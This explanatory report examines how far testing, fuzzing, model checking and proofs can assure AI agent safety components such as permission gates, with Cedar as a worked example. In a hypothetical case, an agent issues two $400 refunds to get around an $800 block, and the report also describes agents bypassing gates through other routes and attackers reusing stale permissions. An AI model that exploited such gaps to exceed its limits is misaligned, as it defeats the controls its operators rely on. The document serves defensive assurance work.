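# How Much Assurance Testing, Model Checking and Proof Give for AI Safety Tools

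## AI safety components and four ways to check them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools to do things like run commands, edit files, send emails and issue refunds. The model only produces text. Other software reads that text and performs the actions, and developers put much of their safety software there. A *safety component* is software that is meant to prevent or detect harmful behaviour by an AI system. Many safety components are ordinary programs, so engineers can check them by testing, exhaustive search and mathematical proof, as they already do with databases and aircraft controls. It is less clear what a buyer or auditor can conclude when a component passes, because each check addresses a narrower question than whether the AI system is safe.

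Five kinds of component are common in AI safety tools. A *permission gate* allows or refuses each action that the agent requests. A *policy engine*, often part of a gate, determines what a set of written rules implies for a request. A *sandbox* confines whatever the agent runs to certain files and network addresses. A *parser* turns raw text, such as a command or a policy file, into a structure that other programs can examine. A *logger* keeps a record for people to review. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends most of these components. Its recommendations include a central policy decision for each action and logs that the agent cannot write to.

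### Conventional code and learned classifiers

The same guidance recommends layers of guardrails, from rule-based filters to machine-learning detectors, and these need different evidence that they work. For a gate or a parser, developers can specify the correct output for each input in advance. A learned classifier is a model trained to judge, for example, whether a command looks destructive. Nobody has an exact definition of "destructive" to check it against, so developers run it on a sample and count the mistakes.

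Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of a classifier that reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in place of the user. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and would have let the other 116 through. This result applies only to the commands tested. On a different set, synthetic attacks from the safety firm Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and Anthropic warns readers not to take 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

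The usual claim about a permission gate is that it *never* allows a request that a rule forbids. A single counterexample refutes this claim, but would not refute an 89% claim. Exact behavior also has a drawback, because a conventional program that mishandles an odd input will normally do so every time, and an attacker who finds that input can use it repeatedly.

Conventional checks are also attractive because language models now write so much code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a model reviewing another model's code will tend to miss the kinds of fault the first model tends to make, while deterministic tools and proofs do not share this weakness for the kinds of fault they cover. Real products combine conventional components with learned ones. In Claude Code, conventional permission rules run before the classifier, but auto mode sets aside any rules broad enough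 to let arbitrary code through. A proof about the rules would provide no evidence about the classifier.

### A permission gate and two requirements

For example, each time a customer service agent for an online shop tries to act, the gate receives a request that identifies the user the agent is working for, the action, and the resource, meaning the thing acted on. The gate also receives details such as the amount of money. It has a policy, which is a list of rules that each permit or forbid requests meeting some condition. If at least one permit rule matches the request and no forbid rule does, the gate returns "allow"; otherwise it returns "deny".

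*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) whose engine decides requests in just this way. Cedar's developers call each rule a "policy" and the user a "principal". AWS now places Cedar between agents and their tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes two rules that suit the shop. One permits refunds under $500, and the other forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order.

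| Request | Permit rule matches | Forbid rule matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $120 on an order from 30 days ago | yes | no | allow |
| Refund $120 on an order from 120 days ago | yes | yes | deny |
| Refund $800 on an order from 30 days ago | no | no | deny |
| Close the customer's account | no | no | deny |

Two requirements capture what the shop wants from any such gate, whatever the rules happen to be:

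1. The gate allows a request only if some rule permits it.
2. If any rule forbids a request, the gate denies it, no matter what the other rules permit.

In simple logic, with P for a policy, q for a request and ⇒ for "implies":

1. For all P and q: gate(P, q) = allow ⇒ some permit rule in P matches q.
2. For all P and q: some forbid rule in P matches q ⇒ gate(P, q) = deny.

Cedar's documentation lists both as guarantees, named "default-deny" and "forbid-trumps-permit". Together they form a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. The specification is partial, because a gate that denied everything would meet both requirements but be useless to the shop.

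Even a specification this small needs adjusting to the design. *Agentao* (2026) describes a software framework for running agents. The framework's gate has three answers: allow, deny, and prompt, which refers the question to a person. Before checking requirement 2 on that gate, someone would have to decide whether a prompt counts as a denial.

### Four ways to check the gate

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes how AWS uses all four of the methods below on its own services. In this report, a *harness* is the small program that passes inputs to the code being tested or proved, and an *oracle* is whatever decides whether the result of a test run is right or wrong.

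In *property-based testing*, a generator produces random policies and requests, the harness passes each pair to the gate, and the two requirements serve as the oracle. When the gate returns "allow", the test checks that a permit rule matches; when a forbid rule matches, it checks that the gate returns "deny". The test needs its own code for matching rules, because reusing the gate's code would repeat its mistakes. A pass produces a line of output reporting, say, 10,000 cases and no failures.

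*Fuzzing* usually starts from raw input, such as sample policy files and requests. The fuzzer alters these more or less blindly and keeps any variant that makes the program execute code it had not reached before. By default, the oracle detects only crashes and hangs. Engineers can add the two requirements to the harness so that a wrongly allowed request also counts as a failure. Disselkoen and colleagues run each of their tests on Cedar under a fuzzer for six hours a day, and a pass means that the fuzzer found no failure in that time.

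*Model checking* automatically searches every reachable state of a system, or of a simplified model of it. Suppose the model has two users, two actions and two resources, and each rule names exactly one of each. That makes 8 possible requests and 16 possible rules (a permit and a forbid for each request), hence 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies and 524,288 pairs of policy and request. The checker covers every pair. If the gate also has a memory, such as a record of one-time approvals, the checker explores the possible orders of events as well. When a check fails, the checker produces a step-by-step trace to the bad state. A pass means the checker found no violation in any reachable state of that model. Adding a third user raises the count to about 201 million pairs, and the smaller search does not cover the new ones.

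A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, has no such limit on size. An engineer states a requirement as a theorem about all policies and all requests and supplies a proof, and the tool checks each step. The proof for requirement 2 is short. If a forbid rule matches the request, the gate's list of matching forbid rules is not empty. The gate returns "allow" only when that list is empty, so it returns "deny". Cedar's developers proved this theorem in Lean, and AWS likewise states that the answer is always deny if the policies include a forbid that the request satisfies. A pass means that the *kernel*, the small core that accepts or rejects proofs, has accepted the proof. The Lean project describes the kernel as the only part that users have to trust.

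These four checks differ in how much they cover. A test result holds for the inputs tried, whether a person or a program chose them. A model-checking result holds for the whole model, and a theorem holds for every case its statement covers. Cedar's theorems are about a model written in Lean. Customers run a separate program written in Rust, which the developers test against the model.

A pass from a model checker or a proof assistant is worth little unless the tool is *sound*, meaning that it never approves a false statement. Logicians also call an argument sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and all the premises are true. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, uses this second sense. An argument can be unsound even when it relies on a sound tool. For example, a sound proof assistant may accept a correct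 proof about Cedar's model, but the argument that the gate customers run therefore never overrides a prohibition is unsound if the Rust program behaves differently from the model.

The same standard defines *assurance* as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assuring a gate therefore requires a claim and its conditions, such as "this version of the gate denies every request that a forbid rule matches, for policies of up to one megabyte". Engineers can then collect evidence for the claim and set out their reasoning in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

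### The right rules and a safe system

All four methods compare a program with a specification, which engineers call *verification*. *Validation* means checking whether the specification was the right one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual mnemonic, "did we build the system right?" for verification and "did we build the right system?" for validation. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, makes much the same distinction. Its *verification* entry requires objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements, and its *validation* entry requires evidence about the requirements for a specific intended use. But the validation entry also lists a definition from the systems engineering body INCOSE, under which validation checks whether a system satisfies specified requirements, which most people call verification. A buyer who reads "validated"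 in a brochure may therefore need to ask which meaning is intended.

For the shop, the gap first appears in the policy. AWS gives an example of a faulty rule that permits a bulk discount when the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items. Every order qualifies, so even a correct gate will allow them all. AWS's analysis software catches this mistake because a condition that excludes nothing is suspicious in any policy. But no software can detect from the policy alone that a refund limit of $500 should have been $50. Cedar's documentation makes its developers responsible for evaluating policies correctly and its users responsible for writing the right ones.

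The word "matches" in requirement 2 leaves a subtler gap. Suppose a forbid rule refers to a fact that is missing, such as the date of the order. Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation ends in an error, so the forbid rule does not count as matching. Requirement 2 is still met, but the refund may go through. Users can largely prevent this by running Cedar's validator, which checks their rules in advance against a description of the data. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a compiler that turns written policies into gates for agents, deals with the same problem by favouring preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the action, while a forbidden-type rule silently lets it pass. Errors of this sort are in the specification, not the engine, so, as Ghanem points out, they survive every check that compares the program with the specification.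 Ghanem would therefore keep people in charge of the specification, however much of the checking is automated.

Even if both the gate and its policy are right, the system around them can still do harm. Safety engineers treat safety as an emergent property, one that depends on how the parts interact, and Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen when every component follows its specification. For example, the shop's policy blocks a refund of $800, but the agent could issue two refunds of $400 on the same order without breaking any rule, because the policy applies to each request separately.

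Kroll and colleagues mainly criticise people who infer a system's safety from a model's benchmark scores. The criticism also applies to gates, but gates have one advantage. If every action of the agent passes through the gate, a limit that holds for the gate holds for everything the agent does. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition. AWS's gate covers tool calls that go through its gateway, so an agent with another route to the payment system can bypass it. Cedar decides what a user may do but relies on the application to establish who the user is. Permissions can also go out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe a support agent that keeps relying on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker takes over one of its add-ons and uses those permissions to reach account functions that should have needed a fresh check for each request.

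Engineers have methods for finding such conditions before an attacker does. One of them, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), studies how events and interactions in the whole system could lead to an unacceptable loss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced AI and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

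## What passing tests and fuzzing runs show

An ordinary unit test checks one example, such as a refund of $120 on a recent order. A property-based test checks a general fact about the system, which *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) calls a property. The developer writes the property as a function that takes an input and returns true or false, and the testing framework searches for an input that makes it return false. For the shop's gate, the property can be requirement 2, which says that the answer is "deny" if a forbid rule matches.

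### Generating, running and shrinking

The first step is to write the generator, and it is easy to write one that tests almost nothing. Suppose it picks from 100 users, 100 actions and 100 resources, and each policy has five forbid rules that each name one user, one action and one resource. Any one rule then matches a request one time in a million. In a run of 10,000 cases, a forbid rule will probably never match, so the property holds trivially every time. With only two users, two actions and two resources, a forbid rule matches in about 49% of cases. Both runs report 10,000 cases and no failures, so an auditor also needs to know how many cases met the property's "if" condition.

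When a case fails, the framework *shrinks* it by deleting rules and simplifying values, running the test again, and keeping any smaller version that still fails. If a gate wrongly stops at the first matching rule, the first policy to expose the bug might have 14 rules with random names. After shrinking, only two rules remain, a permit followed by a forbid, and the developer can see the mistake at once.

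### The fuzzing loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer needs no generator, only a few sample inputs and a harness. It then repeats a short loop, often thousands of times a second:

1. Pick an input from the collection, which at first holds only the samples, called *seeds*.
2. Mutate it by flipping bits, deleting a stretch or splicing in part of another input.
3. Run the program on the result and record which parts of the code it executes.
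4. If the input reached new code, add it to the collection. Otherwise discard it.

Keeping inputs that reach new code makes a large difference. A random string of six bytes spells "forbid" about once in 280 trillion tries. But if a parser checks the word one letter at a time, each correct letter reaches new code, so a fuzzer that keeps those inputs may need only a few thousand tries. Runtime Verification's *The Engineered Chaos Bugs Fear* (2026) gives an example from the blockchain Monad. The company, which sells both fuzzing and formal verification, rebuilt a harness for Monad's compiler to use coverage guidance, and within minutes it hit a failure that the original generator had missed in hours.

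Many memory errors cause neither a crash nor a hang, so a fuzzer with only its default oracle misses them. In C and C++, a program can read past the end of a block of memory and continue with whatever data is there. *Sanitizers* make such errors visible. With AddressSanitizer, the best-known one, the compiler adds a check to memory accesses and puts forbidden zones around each block, so the program stops at the bad read and reports it. Other sanitizers detect data races and undefined arithmetic. Sanitizers catch fewer errors in a gate written in Rust, such as Cedar's, because Rust's compiler already rejects most memory errors in ordinary code.

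A large number of crashes is also a poor guide to quality. FuzzingBrain, a project that uses language models to write harnesses, describes an overnight run that ends with 24,000 crashing inputs. Nearly all are duplicates. Perhaps a few dozen are distinct, and maintainers will accept only a small fraction of those as real bugs. Sometimes the harness is at fault. The maintainers of FlatBuffers, a library for reading binary data, tell callers to run its verifier on untrusted data first, so a crash in a harness that skips this step does not count against the library.

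### The failure rate after a clean run

Suppose a run ends with no failures. If each trial has the same probability p of a wrong answer, and the trials are independent, then n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls as p rises. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Any failure rate above this value would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such runs, and in this sense 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. It does not mean that the true rate is below 3/n with 95% probability. To say that, someone would also need a view of which rates were plausible before the test.

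The table applies the bound to a gate that handles ten million requests a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong answers a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.01 |

Even the last row gives less assurance than it seems to. The gate handles about 3.65 billion requests a year, so at a failure rate of one in a billion, it has a 97% chance of giving at least one wrong answer that year.

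In a well-known 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used this kind of arithmetic to show that testing such software long enough to measure its reliability is impractical. They took a typical aviation target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years on average with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies in parallel.

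Developers normally fix each bug they find. Strictly, the count of clean trials then starts again, because the program has changed. Butler and Finelli also considered *reliability growth models*, a popular way to try to use the earlier trials by extrapolating from the trend in failure probability. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extrapolating from this trend, they found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

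Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, reached a similar conclusion about software that needs ultra-high dependability. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A year of faultless service would then justify only about even odds on a second. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, still highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

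Running billions of trials is more practical for a permission gate than for a flight computer. Butler and Finelli allow for an exception where tests run much faster than real use, and a simple gate can decide a request in microseconds. At 100,000 trials a second, three billion take a little over eight hours. Butler and Finelli add that someone must also judge whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it, but a program can check the gate's answers against the property automatically. It is harder to establish that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, and that the test would detect a wrong answer.

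### Attackers, generators and real use

The bound holds for requests like those in the test. A generator that invents policies with two users and two resources does not produce requests in the same proportions as the shop's agent will, so the test can make a fault look more or less important than it is. Keles filed more than 500 bug reports in a month while developing a property-based testing tool, and wondered whether bugs that billions of people had never hit were important. A fault that the generator almost never triggers could also come up every day in the shop. Replaying recorded requests brings the trials closer to real use, at least until the shop gives the agent a new model or tool and the mix of requests changes.

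The 3/n bound applies to accidents, and applying it to attacks would require knowing how attackers choose their inputs. Suppose the gate mishandles any user name that contains one particular sequence of eight bytes. A random eight-byte string has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being that sequence, so three billion random trials would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who has read the source code can use it on the first try.

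Fuzzing looks closer to what an attacker does, since it seeks out unusual inputs, but it violates the second premise, that trials are independent. Each input descends from earlier ones that happened to reach new code, so the number of executions can't be used as n in the formula. Cedar's developers fuzz each of their tests for six hours a day, but translating that effort into a failure rate would require a further model of how fuzzers discover things.

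### Estimating what a fuzzer has yet to find

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrows such a model from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a forest never sees every species, but can estimate how many remain from how many turned up only once. In fuzzing, each input is a sample, and a "species" can be a path through the code or an error. The *Good–Turing estimator*, which statisticians developed for this kind of problem, puts the probability that the next input will show something new at

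f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n inputs. The idea is that a species seen once is one that the sampling nearly missed, so many such species suggest that others are still missing.

If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 40 paths came up exactly once, the chance that the next input will reach a new path is about 40 in a million. If no error has appeared so far, any error would also be something new, so the chance of exposing one on the next input should be no higher than that. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) presents this as an upper bound on the residual risk. For a million independent trials, it is looser than the 3 in a million from the earlier formula, but an engineer can also use the same counts to forecast how much a longer run would discover, which helps in deciding when to stop. The figure is still an estimate, and it can drop to zero when every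 path has come up at least twice, even though a rare error may remain.

The method assumes that the chance of seeing each behavior stays the same during the run, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes it. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further, which makes nearby behavior more likely. *STADS* calls this adaptive bias and sets out to measure it. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) showed that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a run that is orders of magnitude longer. They proposed corrected estimators, which better forecast what this fuzzer would find next but still don't account for an attacker who searches differently.

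### The oracle problem

Both calculations count only failures that the test detects. If the oracle detects a fraction d of wrong answers, a clean run of n trials bounds the true failure rate at about 3/(nd). With d at 0.01, the gate could still give up to about 3,000 wrong answers a day after a million clean trials, instead of 30. If the test's code for matching rules contains the same mistake as the gate's, d is zero for that mistake, and no number of trials can bound how often it causes wrong answers.

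Researchers call the difficulty of telling right answers from wrong ones the *oracle problem*. A software-testing lecture from the New Jersey Institute of Technology explains that crash detection is a weak oracle because it checks only for behavior that is wrong in any program, such as crashing, and most bugs in most programs don't cause a crash. A basic fuzzer would not detect a gate that answers "allow" when it should answer "deny" without crashing.

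matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, works through a small example from a widely used Rust library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern ".abb|b" means any character followed by "abb", or else a single "b". In the text "zabb" the first match is the whole string, but an older version of the library returned just "b". Someone's generic fuzzer had missed this, for want of anything to compare the answer with. matklad wrote a fuzzer with a source of right answers, and it found a different bug in the same version and then the one in question. As matklad admits, this is weak evidence for the power of fuzzing, since the author knew what to look for. Still, a mistake like this could matter in a gate that uses patterns to recognise dangerous commands.

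matklad's general advice is to write a second, slower version of an algorithm that is simple enough to trust, and to compare the two. Runtime Verification did something similar in an audit of Mithril, a program that takes part in the Solana blockchain network and has to agree exactly with the existing reference program. The auditors fed both the same inputs and treated every disagreement as a lead. Cedar's developers do the same when they test their Rust engine against the Lean model. This kind of oracle can check every answer, where a property such as requirement 2 checks only some. It misses any mistake that both versions share, and two programmers who read the same ambiguous sentence in a manual may well make the same one.

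Donaldson (2026), who moved from formal methods to fuzzing about a decade ago, sees the oracle problem as the link between the two fields. Detecting wrong answers automatically requires a precise statement of what the right answers are, and so does a proof.

### How many planted faults do properties catch?

Nobody knows d for a real gate, because nobody has a list of its remaining faults. Researchers therefore plant faults and count how many the tests catch, a method called *mutation testing*. *Teralizer* (2025) gives a small example. A function returns the absolute value of x by checking whether x is at least 0, and a mutation changes the check to whether x equals 0. A unit test that tries only 0 still passes. A property-based test that tries other values soon gets −5 for an input of 5 and fails.

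*Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, uses planted faults rather than code coverage because tests that execute more of the code do not always find more bugs. Its developers choose the faults by hand so that each one definitely violates the specification. Practitioners seem to check their properties with planted faults less often than they could. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites interviews in which 7 of 30 people said they used mutation testing to find out whether a property was testing anything, and 8 said they looked at examples.

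*Oracles That Cannot Fail* also cites an evaluation of 40 Python projects, whose tests detected 1,610 mutations. Unit tests caught 1,365 of these and property-based tests caught 467, including 245 that the unit tests missed. The totals are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because they depend on how many tests of each kind a project happened to have. They do suggest that a buyer should not accept property-based tests as a replacement for unit tests.

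*PROGRESS* (2026) evaluated 880 properties that a tool had generated automatically. Of these, 816 held on the original code, and those 816 caught 328 of 562 planted faults (58%). They did best on faults that directly changed the program's visible behavior, but caught only 20% of faults at the boundary of a condition and 30% of faults in arithmetic. Boundary faults are a particular concern for a gate whose policy permits refunds "under $500". If the engine treats "under" as "at most", the only amount it gets wrong is exactly $500. A generator that picks amounts evenly, to the cent, from $0 to $10,000 will try that amount about once in a million cases. Developers who think of this problem can fix it by making the generator favor values at and around each limit.

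The experiment also discarded the 64 properties that failed on the original code, treating them as false alarms. That makes sense for measuring planted faults, but in ordinary use, a property that fails on the existing code may have exposed a real bug.

A catch rate of 58% is a share of faults, while d is a share of wrong answers. One undetected fault might cause nearly all the wrong answers, so the catch rate is not an estimate of d. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to catch than the ones programmers make by accident. The PBT-Bench paper, *Benchmarking AI Agents on Property-Based Bug Discovery*, deliberately uses hard ones. It plants 365 faults in 40 Python libraries, all missed by the libraries' existing unit tests, and gives AI agents only the official documentation.

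### Properties written by AI agents

Writing good properties takes time, but language models can now do much of the work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads a Python module, infers properties from its code and documentation, then writes and runs the tests. According to Anthropic, where some of the team worked, the agent inferred properties from type annotations, comments, function names and the descriptions that programmers attach to functions. The team tried the agent on 100 popular packages and reviewed a sample of its bug reports by hand. They judged 56% of the sample valid, and 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers.

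The agent finds real bugs in heavily used software, and a bit under half of its alarms are false. It is still useful for finding bugs, because a person can dismiss a false alarm. Assurance depends on how often a property is too weak to fail when the code is wrong, which a review of bug reports cannot show. The risk is greater when the agent infers properties from the code itself, since it may take a mistake in the code for the intended behavior.

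### Bugs that a clean fuzzing run leaves behind

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two automated tools that Google runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is a language-model agent that reviews new code and writes a test case for each bug it suspects. Of the reports filed between April and September 2026, the bug tracker classed 178 from Fuzzilli and 95 from BigSleep as vulnerabilities. After Groß removed duplicates and reports that had led to no fix, 37 from Fuzzilli and 45 from BigSleep remained.

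Only about 25% of the bugs were common to both tools. This method tends to underestimate overlap, and dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found roughly 60% overlap. Either way, each tool can find many vulnerabilities that the other cannot, even in a program with one of the more mature fuzzing set-ups. Groß recommends using both. One of BigSleep's early finds, which the comparison left out because it had little security impact, was that a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not yet work properly. Such a mechanism is similar to a permission gate, and this kind of failure need not cause a crash.

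Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite, the compression libraries zstd and brotli, and the image library image-png. They then had the model Claude Mythos 5 look for each bug three times with each of four methods.

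These results come from *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. When the researchers told the model which rule each bug broke, informal proofs found all 21 bugs and plain code review found 20. In the proofs, the model tried to show that the code was correct, but no proof assistant checked its arguments. Symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead down each path, found 13. Fuzzing with checks that the model wrote found one.

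The fuzzing result is striking because the model had been given the rule. It could still miss a bug by failing to turn the rule into a working check or by never generating an input that broke the rule, and the totals do not separate these failures. A real tester would not have the hint. Without it, code review found 11 of the bugs and informal proofs found 8. The set is small, and Antipov notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs, which would help methods that rely on reading code more than it would help fuzzing. The four mature libraries may also be a hard test for fuzzing if earlier fuzzing has already removed the bugs it finds easily. Donaldson notes that, in general, the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the software already is as on how good the fuzzer is.

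The same study found new faults in software that enforces permissions. In macOS, any local user could take over the machine by using a helper program that runs with full privileges to change the owner of system files. Protections against memory errors do not stop this attack because it involves no memory error. In Linux, the informal proofs exposed more than a hundred violations in the eBPF verifier, the part of the kernel that decides whether a small program is safe to run inside it. One violation, in the kernel since 2020, came from applying a rule about null pointers to a 32-bit comparison where the rule did not hold. The verifier would then approve a program that read memory it should not, which let a local user gain extra privileges.

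## What model checking shows

Some faults depend on the order of events, which ordinary tests and fuzzers barely control. Suppose an agent asks the shop's gate for permission to issue a refund. The gate checks and approves the request, and a moment later a tool sends the money. If a manager revokes the agent's permission between the two steps, the refund still goes out. Programmers call this a *race*, because the outcome depends on which event comes first. A model checker finds races by trying every order of events.

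### Searching every reachable state

An engineer first writes a model of the gate, which consists of variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them. Many engineers write such models in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several things happen at once, and search them with a program called TLC. In the race model, one variable records whether the permission is in force. Another records whether the agent is waiting, approved, refused, done or "late", which means that the refund went out after the revocation. The engineer also writes an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. Here the invariant is that no agent is ever late.

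The search has four steps:

1. Check the invariant in the starting states, then put them in a queue and in a set of visited states.
2. Take the next state from the queue and work out every state that a single step can produce from it.
3. Check the invariant in each of these, and add any new ones to both the queue and the visited set.
4. Repeat until a state breaks the invariant or the queue is empty.

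With one agent, this model has eight reachable states. The checker prints a three-step counterexample in which the gate checks the agent's permission, the manager revokes it, and the agent then acts too late. According to TLA+'s documentation, breadth-first search reaches every state by a shortest path, so the trace has no unnecessary steps.

If the queue empties before TLC finds a violation, every reachable state almost certainly satisfies the invariant. According to *TLC Model Checker*, TLC stores a hash of each visited state instead of the state itself, so if two states shared a hash, it would skip one of them. With 64-bit hashes and 400 million distinct states, the chance of a collision is about 0.4%.

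A gate that hangs forever also satisfies the invariant. Ruling that out requires a *liveness* property, such as "Every approved refund eventually goes out." To refute it, the checker has to find a loop in which an approved refund never goes out. Engineers check liveness properties less often, partly because the search takes more computation.

### Counting the orders of events

One agent with two steps and one revocation give three orderings:

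- Revoke, check, act: the gate refuses the refund.
- Check, act, revoke: the refund goes out while the permission is in force.
- Check, revoke, act: the refund goes out too late.

With n agents there are 2n + 1 events, which could come in (2n + 1)! orders. But each agent's check has to precede its action, which halves the count once per agent and leaves (2n + 1)!/2ⁿ orders.

| Agents | Orderings | Share with a late refund | Reachable states |
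|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 53% | 34 |
| 5 | 1,247,400 | 79% | 3,368 |
| 10 | about 50 quadrillion | 90% | 9,824,674 |

Tests can miss this race because real timing strongly favors some orderings. If all orderings were equally likely, the first few runs would expose it. Suppose the gap between check and action lasts 50 microseconds, and a test revokes the permission at a random moment in a one-second run. The revocation lands in the gap about once in 20,000 runs, so a suite of 10,000 runs has a 61% chance of missing the race. A test that only revokes permissions between requests will never find it. Other races occur only under one exact order of events, which with five agents would come up once in 1,247,400 runs even if all orderings were equally likely.

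Such faults can last for years in widely used code. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which AI agents write TLA+ models of existing programs, check them, and try to reproduce any failure in the real code. The tool found a deadlock at least five years old in libgomp, the GCC compiler's library for parallel programs. The deadlock happens only if a sleeping thread wakes by an unusual route at the wrong moment. Once the model checker had found the order of events, the tool added a delay at the right place in the code, which made the deadlock happen every time.

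A model checker explores each state once, so it does not have to list all the orderings, many of which pass through the same states. The number of states still grows fast. In the race model, each agent can be in three conditions while the permission is in force and five afterwards, so n agents have 3ⁿ + 5ⁿ reachable states, or about 95 trillion for 20 agents. One search by Specula generated 1.9 billion states, 393 million of them distinct, for a single module of a blockchain program. In the mailing-list thread *Where is the code for the state space traversal algorithm in TLC?* (2022), a TLA+ user recommends keeping models to three elements, or five at most.

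### Small models and large systems

Passing a check with three agents supports a claim about 300 only if faults in the large system also appear in the small one. Specula's results give this premise some support. Model checking exposed 200 bugs, 187 of them through the breadth-first search described above. The median counterexample for those 187 was 9 steps long, and about 90% had no more than 18 steps. However, a search that runs out of time at a certain depth cannot find bugs that take more steps to reach, which weakens this evidence. The other 13 bugs came from long random runs of the models, which go deeper but skip most states.

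A small model can miss a fault that appears only when a list fills up. Suppose the gate has room for 16 recent revocations and drops the oldest when a 17th arrives. A model with three agents and one revocation each never fills the list. An engineer who knows about the limit can reduce it to two in the model, so that three revocations are enough to expose the fault, but one who has never noticed the limit will probably leave it out of the model.

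### When the model differs from the code

Suppose the shop fixes the race by having the gate look up the permission again when the refund goes out. The engineer models the lookup and the refund as one indivisible step, and the checker finds no violation. But in the real system, the refund is a message to a payment company, and the lookup and the message are separate steps. The permission can still change between them, so the race remains, though the gap is shorter.

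AI systems that write models make this kind of mistake too. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, set out to measure how well language models can write TLA+ models of real programs. The benchmark has eleven systems. Four are small components of an operating system called Asterinas, such as locks, and seven are distributed systems, in which several computers have to coordinate. The AI receives the source code and a list of the actions to model, and its answer gets four scores:

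- *Syntax:* whether the answer is valid TLA+.
- *Runtime:* the share of its actions that TLC can execute without an error.
- *Conformance:* the share of the real program's actions that the model reproduces correctly when compared with recorded runs.
- *Invariants:* the share of the required properties that hold in the model.

In the original tests, four language models did well on a spinlock, a simple lock with about 200 lines of code. They did badly on Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on a shared log. Only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a formal model of Etcd that reached the conformance check, and its better attempt scored 15%.

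SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, by the team behind Specula, reports a rerun on eleven newer language models. Most scored close to 100% on syntax. Runtime scores ranged from 30% to 92%, and the leading models averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The team's first warning sign had been a TLA+ model of Etcd that Claude wrote, which compiled, ran and looked polished but was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. Checking it would have tested the published protocol but provided almost no evidence about Etcd itself.

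Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, another coordination system, contained subtler errors. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and when a server changes its vote, the new one overwrites the old. The model kept both, so it could count a vote that the server had withdrawn. It also mishandled messages from a later round of the election. A real server first advances its clock to match the message and then processes it. Sonnet merged these steps into one condition that blocked the message, which removed states that real servers enter in every election.

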